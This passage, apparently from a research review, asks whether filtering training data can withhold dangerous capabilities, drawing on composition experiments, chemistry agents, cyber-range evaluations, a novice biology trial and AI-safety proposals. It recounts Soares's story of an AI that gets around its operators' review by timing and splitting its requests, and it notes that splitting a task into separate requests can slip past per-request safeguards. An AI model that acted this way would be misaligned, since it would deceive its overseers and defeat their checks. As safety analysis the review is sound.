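where r is the answer's reward and μ is the average reward of the eight. If all eight are wrong, A is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Suppose that it solves a five-part chain once in 10,000 tries. Only about one group in 1,250 will then contain a success. A few supervised examples of joined problems can raise the success rate enough for reinforcement to begin. Countdown showed the same sensitivity. The smaller models often settled for the small reward for correct formatting and stopped reasoning. None of three runs escaped this when Park and colleagues left out all the hard right-heavy patterns. The 7-billion-weight model didn't fall into the trap, probably because it got enough puzzles right from the start.

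Most of these results can be explained if practising some combinations of skills helps a model with other combinations, while practising the skills separately usually doesn't. If so, Countdown is the more relevant experiment for a withheld skill, because a leading model has already practised a huge variety of combinations in coding, mathematics and research, and the dangerous one may be among the few it has missed. But most of the models trained in these experiments had 8 billion weights or fewer, so the results are only weak evidence of how far a much stronger model could go beyond what it practised.

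### Better combinations or better choices

A model that is more accurate after reinforcement learning may have learned a new combination of skills, or it may now choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. To distinguish these, Fu and Liu let each model answer more than once. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that started from a supervised model, on SCAN and three other tests, most of which ask the model to turn a question or sentence into a formal representation.

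Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training on every test. On the long SCAN sequences, the 8-billion-parameter model got 11 percent right on its first attempt after supervised training. Reinforcement learning raised that to 19 percent when only fully correct answers were rewarded, and to 24 percent with partial credit for the right actions and the right structure. But with ten attempts, the supervised model found the right answer 23.8 percent of the time, and the best model trained with reinforcement learning did so 24.4 percent of the time. On this test, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give the right answer first, and barely increased how often it found the right answer in ten attempts. That helps a user who can't check the answers much more than one who can pick out the right answer from several attempts.

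Fu and Liu also studied the models' incorrect outputs. Supervised models relied more heavily on phrases that were common in their training data, as if they defaulted to familiar combinations when given an unfamiliar one.

The remaining failures came from combining many correct pieces. On the long SCAN sequences, the model trained with partial credit included 98 percent of the necessary kinds of action and matched 92 percent of the positions in the overall structure, but its whole answer was right only 23 percent of the time.

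### Skills that appear only in the prompt

A model can also try to combine skills it has just learned from a prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 open-weight models on nine such tasks. In one task, an asterisk before two words means the model should replace each word with its opposite, and a number sign after them means it should swap their order. With both marks, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The prompt gives examples of each mark separately and a few with both.

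Adding examples of both marks together helped, but adding examples of each mark alone made most models worse. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5 percent as the number of examples of each separate skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often applied only one of the operations, and they were more likely to apply an operation when the prompt contained more examples of it. They seemed to match the new question to similar-looking examples without detecting that it had two steps.

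Writing out the intermediate step in the combined examples didn't stop the decline. Labeling every example with its place in the sequence worked better, so that an example of swapping showed step 1 as unknown and filled in steps 2 and 3. With 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 80.8 to 87.2 percent. For the newer Llama 3.3 70B, writing out the intermediate step raised accuracy from 77.2 to 92.2 percent, and the labels added nothing. The problem may therefore be fading as models improve, but Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time.

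Mathematical analysis explains why it can help to label which step each example belongs to. If a learner treats a task with T steps as one indivisible rule, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to T. If it knows which examples belong to which step, the number grows only with the logarithm of T. Someone trying to teach a model a dangerous procedure would get more from a complete worked case, or from notes on where each technique fits, than from a manual that describes each technique in a separate chapter. This agrees with the results on Kalamang, where translated sentences improved models' translations far more than grammatical explanations did.

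### How errors add up over many steps

A model that can combine skills may still fail a long task because it makes one mistake somewhere along the way. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes T steps without an error with probability

p^T

If errors are independent, a model that is right 95 percent of the time at each step has a 19 percent chance of getting all 32 steps right. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance is 72 percent, and a 90 percent chance requires 99.7 percent accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to simulated cyberattacks that take dozens of steps.

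He and colleagues prove a version that doesn't need mistakes to be independent. If ε is a model's error rate on single-skill tasks, its chance of failing a task with T steps is at most

C · ε

where C measures how poorly the single-skill tasks represent the situations that arise in the middle of a long one. C is T at best, so a model with an error rate of 1 percent fails a 32-step task at most 32 percent of the time. If a long task often leads to situations that were rare in practice, C is much larger and the guarantee becomes worthless. If a task has several branches open at once, the model faces a choice among several possible next steps, which single-skill practice never presents. Even a perfect score on the separate skills then guarantees nothing.

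Noticing mistakes changes the calculation. Suppose that a model notices a fraction d of its errors immediately, tries those steps again until it sees no error, and never rejects a correct step. It then gets each step right with probability

p′ = p / (1 − (1 − p) · d)

because the denominator leaves out the attempts that it throws away. The table gives the chance of completing 32 steps.

| Errors noticed and retried | 95% right per attempt | 99% right per attempt |
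|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 72% |
| Half | 44% | 85% |
| 90 percent | 85% | 97% |
| 99 percent | 98% | more than 99% |

A model that gets 95 percent of steps right and notices nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99 percent right and notices half. Retrying also adds few steps. The 95 percent model needs an average of about 34 attempts to complete a 32-step task. If it could only check the final result and start over, it would need about five complete runs, or 165 steps. A 320-step task would take about 13 million runs this way.

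*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around this difference. The task was a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which repeats the same simple kind of move. The researchers gave each step to a separate call to a model, since the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps assigned to one call. They threw away any answer that was too long or badly formatted, because both were signs of confusion, and asked again. For each step, they kept collecting answers until one led by a fixed number of votes, k. If the model is right with probability p and its wrong answers always agree with each other, the wrong answer wins with probability

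1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If each answer is correct with probability p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes gives about one error in 970,000 steps and a 36 percent chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99 percent and takes about four answers per step.

Voting and retrying work only if the model's mistakes are largely random. If a model always gets a step wrong because it lacks the necessary knowledge, the votes will agree on the wrong answer. Filtering can therefore still keep a model from completing a long task, even if it affects only one step. Suppose a model would get each of 32 steps right 99 percent of the time, but filtering lowers its success rate on one of them to 20 percent. Its chance of completing the task drops from 72 to 15 percent, and retrying won't help unless the model can tell when it has got that step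 right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can usually check the result.

Retrying a step is also hard if the mistake goes unnoticed for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. An agent that accepts a false assumption at step 5 and sees a failure at step 30 has to work out which of 25 steps to redo. A mistake in physical work may also be impossible to undo, because it can use up materials or ruin the sample.

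## Building a dangerous capability from harmless skills

Some harmful tasks require only ordinary skills. To produce a convincing fake invoice, for example, someone has to find out which firms supply a company, write like an accounts department and lay out a page. A model would still be able to do this if its developer deleted every document about fraud from its training data.

### The argument and its premises

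The general argument compares two sets of skills. Let W be the set of skills that developers want to keep, and let N(s) be the skills that step s of a task requires. Suppose that a dangerous task breaks into steps s₁, …, sₙ and that

N(s₁) ∪ N(s₂) ∪ … ∪ N(sₙ) ⊆ W

The set W of skills that developers want includes every skill that any step of the task requires. A filter that leaves W intact therefore leaves the model able to do every step, so developers can block the task only by giving up some skill in W.

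Someone or something also has to find the right steps and pass the result of each one to the next. This can be the model, the user, or a program that sends each step as a separate request. If a program does it this way, a safeguard that judges requests one at a time may miss their overall purpose. The steps must also require only skills that a model can supply. If one of them requires a password, a rare material or a steady hand, the model can't complete the task, however capable it is.

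A filter can also remove written plans. This achieves little for the invoice, because the plan is obvious. But when a task's steps are hard to discover, the plan may be most of what the filter withholds, and the model would have to rederive it. The argument fails if any step needs something outside W, such as a measurement that appears only in hazardous papers. Barez and colleagues' warning that models may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge could therefore hold in some fields but not others.

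### Two chemistry agents from 2023

An *agent* is a language model that can act through software. It issues a command, receives the result and decides what to do next. In 2023, two groups built chemistry agents around GPT-4. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, whose central part is a copy of GPT-4 called the Planner. The Planner has four commands. GOOGLE sends a question to another language model, which searches the web and returns an answer. PYTHON runs a calculation. DOCUMENTATION searches equipment manuals, and EXPERIMENT sends code to laboratory machines or writes a procedure for a person to follow. The Planner receives each result as if the user had typed it, then picks its next command.

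To search a manual, the software converts each section into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the Planner's question in the same way and returns the sections whose lists are closest to the question's. The Planner then learns from those sections in context, much as it would if a user had pasted them in.

Boiko and colleagues first asked several models how to make seven common compounds and graded the answers from 1 to 5, counting anything below 3 as a failure. Only GPT-4 with web search passed on ibuprofen, and it scored 5 in every trial for aspirin and three other compounds. On two others it did worse than some of the models without web access, possibly because those compounds are so common that the models had learned them well in training.

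The equipment tests bear more directly on missing skills, because GPT-4 could not have learned in training to use one of the machines, which heats and shakes samples and came out after its training data ended. Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist to use this machine to run two standard reactions with the chemicals provided. Coscientist looked up the reactions online, calculated the amounts and wrote a program for the laboratory robot. The program contained a wrong command name, which Coscientist corrected after consulting the manual, and it then ran successfully. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction. People moved the sample plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

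Coscientist also wrote working code for a commercial laboratory that runs experiments remotely, in a specialized language that GPT-4 did not know. During that run, an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample, which Boiko and colleagues took as a sign that remote laboratories need automatic quality control. In another test, Coscientist had to identify which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It succeeded only after a person prompted it to think about how colors absorb light.

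The last test measured whether the model could learn from results. Coscientist had 20 tries to find the conditions that gave the most product, with each result taken from a table of past experiments. Boiko and colleagues scored a try with yield y as

A = (y − ȳ) / (y_max − ȳ)

where ȳ is the average yield in the table and y_max the highest. Random choices average 0, and the best possible choice scores 1. Twenty tries covered only 5 to 7 percent of the possible combinations. GPT-4's scores rose as it went along, and it outperformed a standard optimization algorithm. GPT-4 may have seen the tables in training, but Boiko and colleagues think that its first guesses would then have been better.

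The other system, ChemCrow, relied more heavily on specialist software. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, gave GPT-4 a list of 18 tools, describing what each one does and what input it needs. The model writes an assessment of what the task requires, names a tool and supplies the input. The program pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. This repeats until the model has an answer.

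Given short requests in plain English, ChemCrow planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three known catalysts and ran all four syntheses on a robotic platform at IBM. Each yielded the intended compound. When the platform rejected a procedure, for instance because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow revised it until the platform accepted it. ChemCrow also trained a small statistical model to suggest a new compound that would absorb light at 369 nanometers. Chemists made the compound and measured its absorption at 336 nanometers, which Bran and colleagues count as close to the target.

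Bran and colleagues concede that someone with access to the tools could have used them one by one, probably with the same result. GPT-4 chose the tools, connected them and fixed errors along the way. That saves an expert some time, but it could matter much more to someone who can't operate the tools. The tools also supplied much of the chemistry, so filtering the language model's training data would not have removed it. However, the tools can have their own restrictions. ChemCrow looks up the requested molecule and stops if it is a controlled chemical.

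Neither experiment used a filtered model. Both systems show that a language model can combine search, calculation and equipment to do a task that it couldn't do alone. But GPT-4's training data included plenty of chemistry, so the experiments don't show how much chemistry the model itself has to know. The closest evidence on that question is that Coscientist learned to use a new machine from its manual.

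ChemCrow's evaluation also showed that a language model can be a poor judge of chemistry answers. Four chemists compared ChemCrow's answers on 14 tasks with those of GPT-4 without tools. They strongly preferred ChemCrow, except on some easy tasks that GPT-4 could answer from memory. A language model acting as grader preferred plain GPT-4, because GPT-4's answers were fluent and looked complete even when the facts were wrong. An agent that knows little about a subject would have the same trouble noticing its own mistakes, and so would a user who doesn't know the subject.

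### Later research agents

Later research agents did more reasoning and less laboratory work. Google's Co-Scientist works across the sciences. It is unrelated to Boiko and colleagues' Coscientist, which *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes as concentrating on chemistry and running laboratory hardware directly. *Kosmos* (2025) notes that Google's system generates hypotheses but doesn't perform or analyze experiments. The same paper also describes the Virtual Lab, which designed small proteins that neutralize the Covid-19 virus. The Kosmos system takes a dataset and an open-ended goal, runs repeated rounds of data analysis, literature search and hypothesis generation, and then writes up the findings.

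Research has also continued on *self-driving laboratories*, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Two papers on agents for such laboratories are *La Agente Óptima* (2026) and *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026). The second cites a 2026 agent that purifies reaction products and a vision system that monitors the laboratory for safety, two jobs that would otherwise need a person. But *La Agente Óptima* cites a July 2026 paper titled *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*.

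Reviews of the field are cautious too. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* describes most research on language models for catalysis as proof of concept, with narrow tasks, hand-picked tools and a lot of human oversight. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, list the lack of standard benchmarks among the main problems. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of a new agent's success comes from a better language model rather than better tools.

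### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Computer security is a cleaner test of the argument than chemistry, because a model can carry out every step itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, uses two kinds of test. In a *capture-the-flag* task, a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which mostly tests one skill at a time. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model must complete a series of steps that build on earlier ones.

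AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but released it only to selected partners. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

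Mythos Preview was much better at individual skills than at combining them. It solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, a kind no model could solve before April 2025, yet it failed to finish the range, "The Last Ones", in seven of ten attempts. Some of that gap is expected, because small errors add up over many steps. But the gap narrowed quickly. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

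These models had budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI found that they were still making progress at that limit. Results from a fixed budget therefore understate what an attacker with a larger one could get from the same model. This complicates filtering, because developers would have to judge what a model can't do without knowing how long someone will let it try.

The ranges are easier than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A real attacker has to get in and stay unnoticed, and the ranges don't test either skill. However, these seem to be matters of skill and information rather than physical obstacles, so a better model could close more of this gap than it could in a laboratory.

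### Cyber skill as a side effect of better coding

The range results don't show where the skill came from. If it came from training models specifically to attack computers, developers could reduce the danger by stopping that training. But in Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which they call "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model much better at fixing security flaws.

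Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 almost never built a working attack by itself, but Mythos Preview did so far more often. On one set of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, giving it little more than that goal, and had a complete working attack the next morning.

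Anthropic's researchers worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to combine the parts of an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and also join those blocks into a complete one. This is very close to the decomposition argument, in which the danger comes from assembling the parts.

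When Carlini and colleagues say the skill was "not explicitly trained", they mean that nobody set out to teach the model to attack computers. The skill may still have depended on text about computer security, which is common on the open web and so was presumably common in the training data. Practice at fixing faulty code also teaches a model to recognize faults. The flaws the model found in current software were previously unknown, so it can't have memorized them, but it could have learned the general methods from published work. To find out how much of the skill depends on security text, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in whether that text was filtered out of their training data.

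Rates of progress indirectly support Anthropic's explanation. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for security tasks. For general software tasks, the doubling time calculated from the research organization METR's results was 4.2 months. If cyber skill followed from general coding skill, the two would grow at about the same rate. But they would also do so if companies trained both harder at the same time, and AISI's estimates for long tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI's tasks could no longer measure them properly.

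Anthropic has also tried to weaken one model's cyber capabilities while keeping its other skills. It released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. The model was still better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

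Opus 4.7 is the nearest thing to a commercial trial of withholding a computer security skill, but it establishes little. The announcement doesn't specify the method or how much of the skill it removed. Opus 4.7 is also less capable than Mythos Preview across the board, so its weaker cyber skill could reflect weaker general ability. A useful test would compare its security results with those of an otherwise identical model that did not go through the reduction.

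In addition to the reduction, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block requests suggesting high-risk uses, and it invited security professionals who need those abilities to apply for access. Whether the skill belongs in W therefore depends on the user. A filter can't distinguish between users because it gives them all the same model, but Shilov and colleagues' method, which confines a subject to removable weights, would let a developer offer versions with and without it.

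### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, a person usually has to carry out the work that a model plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial, provides the best evidence on how much a model helps with that. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked independently on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off so that automatic blocking couldn't explain a poor result.

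The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did, compared with five of the 76 without. The table compares these results with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial, and with a separate forecast by subject experts and people with strong forecasting records.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
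|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning, three central tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast, three central tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result, three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Result, growing cells (one of the three) | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The low completion rates make the main result hard to interpret. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that at these completion rates the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the evidence from all the tasks after the fact, their best estimate for the three central tasks was a 1.3-fold improvement. An improvement of that size would have meant about seven finishers with language models instead of the four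 observed, so a difference of a few people could change the result from "no effect" to "modest help".

Measures of partial progress favored the models more clearly. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The models seem to have helped people start and make more progress, but not to have helped more of them finish in the time available.

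Some of what the participants lacked was practical skill. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because a video shows what careful work looks like. A lack of this kind of tacit knowledge delayed laboratories that tried to copy the first lasers of their type. But the trial suggests that people can acquire some of it without a teacher. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

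The models' errors also held participants back. One task required a model to analyze genetic sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got both wrong. Novices are poorly equipped to catch such mistakes. Participants with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they chose the right materials no more often than the internet-only group. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and they came to see the models as less useful during the study. Meanwhile, the internet-only group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

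The trial mainly tests the decomposition argument's premise that the steps require only skills a model can supply. That premise was false for novices in 2025, who also needed hands-on ability and the judgment to tell good advice from bad. The participants mostly failed even though the models could answer freely, so filtering did not create the obstacle, which was something the training data never supplied. It would shrink for filtered and unfiltered models alike if better instruction or laboratory robots reduced the need for manual skill. Coscientist already handed much of the manual work to machines, although only for simple reactions in a well-equipped laboratory.

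The trial leaves out other obstacles, which makes it easier than the real thing. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so they didn't have to build or buy anything, and they never joined the tasks into one continuous process. The trial also leaves out some sources of help. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and they point to newer systems for biology that make fewer errors in sequence analysis and in writing procedures. AISI's results show how much models improved at long computer tasks in the following months, but only another trial could measure how much of that improvement carries over to advice for a person at a laboratory bench.

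The result may also not hold for people with more experience. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions, recognize a wrong answer and fit a good one into their work, which might explain why other studies have found that language models speed up trained researchers. Someone with laboratory training already has much of the practical skill that the novices lacked, so they may mainly be missing specialized knowledge. A filter can keep that knowledge from them only if the knowledge lies outside the skills that developers want the model to keep.

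## Withholding knowledge of people and of strategy

A filter for hazardous biology guards against users with bad intentions. Other proposals guard against the AI system itself, which might pursue a goal its developers didn't intend and mislead them so that it can continue. Because misleading people is easier with a good understanding of them, these proposals would leave out that understanding, and sometimes the system's knowledge of its own situation, but keep its ability in science and engineering.

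### Three proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on controlling very capable AI, proposed the *behaviorist genie*. A genie, in this literature, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. According to the page *Behaviorist genie* on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, the designers would stop the genie from modeling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. It might learn that an operator usually replies within an hour, but not what would persuade the operator to do something.

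Yudkowsky hoped that one restriction would reduce several dangers. The system would be less able to manipulate its programmers or improve its own design. It would also be less likely to simulate people in such detail that the simulations could suffer, or to reason closely about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, which might be enough for very important work.

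Garrabrant and Kumar (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, want more research on AI that has no learned model of what people prefer, approve of or do. Their main argument is about checking the AI's work. Suppose that an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. Let g be the share of the AI's designs that are good, a the chance that a good design passes inspection, and b the chance that a bad one does. Then

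P(good | passes) = g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b)

If half the designs are good, and inspectors pass 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones, a design that passes is good 90 percent of the time. An AI that has learned what inspectors like may produce bad designs that look good. If inspectors pass 60 percent of the bad designs instead of 10, a design that passes is good only 60 percent of the time, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. Garrabrant and Kumar compare such an AI to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

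They also worry about programming errors. A sign error that reversed the system's goal would do little harm if the goal were solving puzzles, but could be disastrous if the goal were satisfying human preferences.

Evan Hubinger described a third proposal, STEM AI, in 2020. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools for inspecting its inner workings to check that it thinks about nothing else. He hoped that such a system could still solve problems like protein folding, with large economic benefits. STEM AI is the closest of the three proposals to data filtering because it restricts the training data, but it also relies on the inspection tools. Even a system that thinks only about its assigned problems might build a second system that thinks about other things.

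### What the restrictions would cost

The forget domain for these proposals is very large. Filtering out virology removes a small part of the training text, but people wrote nearly all of the text that language models learn from, and much of it is about people. Garrabrant and Kumar suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video, as today's leading models are.

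Even carefully chosen tasks would contain some information about people. Garrabrant and Kumar point out that a transit system has passengers and that a puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. Designers of a behaviorist genie would need a reliable way to tell when the system was modeling a human, including when it was modeling something that people only partly affect. Arbital discusses having human monitors approve each new subject, but notes that a system might start on a new one every second.

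The restrictions would also rule out some of the most valuable uses. A system with no understanding of people can't work out what they want from a vague request, so someone has to specify each task exactly. Hubinger adds that a STEM AI could not help with research on keeping AI safe. It could even produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no easier to control.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects to the whole approach in a comment on the Arbital page. He would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier, since a system that becomes dangerous when it starts thinking about people must have some deeper fault that would cause trouble anyway. His objection is strong against relying on ignorance to contain a hostile system, but weaker against Garrabrant and Kumar's argument about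 inspection, which applies even to a system that has no hostile aim and has merely learned to produce what inspectors approve.

### Deception from ordinary problem-solving

Even if developers could remove every example of deception from a system's training data, the system might still work out how to deceive. Soares (2023) argues this in *Deep Deceptiveness* with a story about an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory. Training has given the AI mechanisms that shut down any thought leading toward deception.

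The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause long delays. The delays happen because people review the lists, but the AI can't think about the review because its mechanisms block thoughts that would lead toward deception. It therefore treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle and finds that they depend on how long and how unfamiliar the instructions are. When the mechanisms block its next thoughts, it translates the problem into an abstract form and solves it there, a method that has often worked before. The operators become points in a network, and their checking habits become numbers on the links. The AI searches the network and finds a plan, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send about a dozen small requests first. The plan gets around the review, though the AI never had a thought that its mechanisms recognized as deceptive.

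Soares calls the details fanciful. He claims more generally that facts about the world make deception useful to the AI, and that an AI that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit these too. He was criticizing plans to penalize deception during training, but the argument also applies to filtering. A filter removes examples of deception and leaves the general methods that developers want the system to have, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. This is the decomposition argument applied to ways of thinking instead of the steps of a task.

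A simple card game shows how deception can follow from rules alone. A pot holds one unit of money. The first player draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, looks at it, and may bet one more unit. The second player, who can't see the card, must match the bet or give up the pot. If the first player bets only on winning cards, the second player will learn to give up after every bet, and the first player will win an average of 0.5 units per game. Now suppose that the first player also bets on a fraction b of the losing cards. Matching a bet gains the second player 2 units against a bluff and costs 1 unit against a winning card, so matching is no better than giving up as long as

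2b ≤ 1

With b = 1/2, the first player wins an average of 0.75 units, whether the second player matches the bets or gives up. Anyone who can do this calculation will discover bluffing without having seen it. Pluribus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself, with no records of human games, and beat professional players. But Pluribus had exact rules and a score to maximize, whereas an AI working in a laboratory would have to discover that misleading its operators was possible and useful.

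### What the argument assumes

One of Soares's premises is that deceiving the operators would help the system reach its goals. This depends on the system's goals and circumstances, and developers might be able to make it false. Soares's first solution is to build a system that would gain nothing from deception, so that it could consider deceiving its operators and correctly decide against it.

A second premise is that developers can't remove the general skills without severely impairing the system. This is hard to dispute for a system that is supposed to do original research.

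Whether a particular system can combine those skills into a workable deception is an empirical question. The experiments on composition mostly used small models, which recovered some held-out combinations and failed at others. Claude Mythos Preview's results on simulated cyberattacks show that stronger models can join many steps, but that model, unlike the AI in Soares's story, was not told to avoid certain thoughts. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, read a draft of the story and asked why the AI would get around its blocks by such an elaborate route instead of a more mundane one. Soares thought the question was fair. A simpler route would probably be easier for a system to find, so the question weakens the story more than the argument.

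The system also needs facts about the people it deceives. It can work out how to bluff from the rules of a game, but it can't work out by reasoning alone which days a particular operator checks requests carefully. The AI in the story learned this from its own record of delays, which served as experiments on its operators. Withholding knowledge of people could therefore protect against an isolated system that answers a few abstract questions, but much less against an assistant that works with the same people every day.

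The last premise is that the AI in the story has blocks on certain thoughts but no wish to be honest. A system that did want to be honest might use its general skills to look for disguised deception in its own plans. Soares's other solution is a system that never combines its thoughts in a deceptive direction, which he thinks would require a much deeper understanding of its mind than developers have. He also warns that early success would prove little, because a weak system may avoid deception only because it hasn't found the abstract routes to it. That warning is reasonable, but it makes his argument hard to test on current models.

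### Filtering knowledge and filtering tendencies

The filtering experiments provide more evidence about motivation than about strategy. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering kept knowledge about biological threats out of their models, but earlier researchers had found that filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models less safe. To reconcile these results, O'Brien's group conjectures that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its training text. They don't expect it to work on *propensities*, tendencies such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge.

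One of the studies behind the conjecture is by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Neural networks often represent a concept as a direction in their internal representations, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. For concept i, with direction vᵢ of length 1, Li and colleagues measure the overlap as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

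where the maximum runs over all other concepts j. In a tiny network, a rare concept overlapped less with others once the researchers added more examples of it. A concept that has a direction nearly to itself should be easier to suppress without disturbing the rest of the model.

They then trained language models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum they treated as almost entirely toxic, which made up 0 to 25 percent of the total. On one test, scored from 0 to 100, the toxicity of the models' writing rose from 41.4 with clean data to 49.5 with 10 percent toxic data. But steering the models' representations away from toxicity while they wrote worked better on the model trained on 4chan text. With steering strong enough to do similar damage to both models' general language ability, the clean-data model scored 19.8 and the other 8.2.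 The advantage shrank with more than 10 percent toxic data.

In the other study, *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, added dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests, and tagged harmful passages so that the model could steer away from them. Together with filtering, these measures cut the success rate of attacks on a model with 1.7 billion weights from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. But O'Brien and colleagues report that models with filtering alone were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt than unfiltered ones. They also tested variants of Maini and colleagues' filtered model, which didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models.

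The conjecture fits these results, but it came after them, and no one has tested it directly. The studies differ in model size, filters and attacks, as well as in what was filtered out. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, filtering a narrow body of facts from one copy's training data and a broad tendency from the other's, then attack both in the same ways.

If the conjecture is right, an understanding of people is a poor target for filtering. It is imprecise knowledge spread widely through the training text, since novels, news reports, customer complaints and forum arguments all show how people react.

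### Filtering text about AI

Text about AI systems is a smaller target. Training data includes a lot of fiction and research about AI that lies, seeks power or resists shutdown, and models may learn from it to predict such behavior from an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, using O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as the baseline. One model was trained on data filtered to exclude documents that discussed AI or mentioned hostile nonhuman intelligences such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. Two other models were trained on all the data plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

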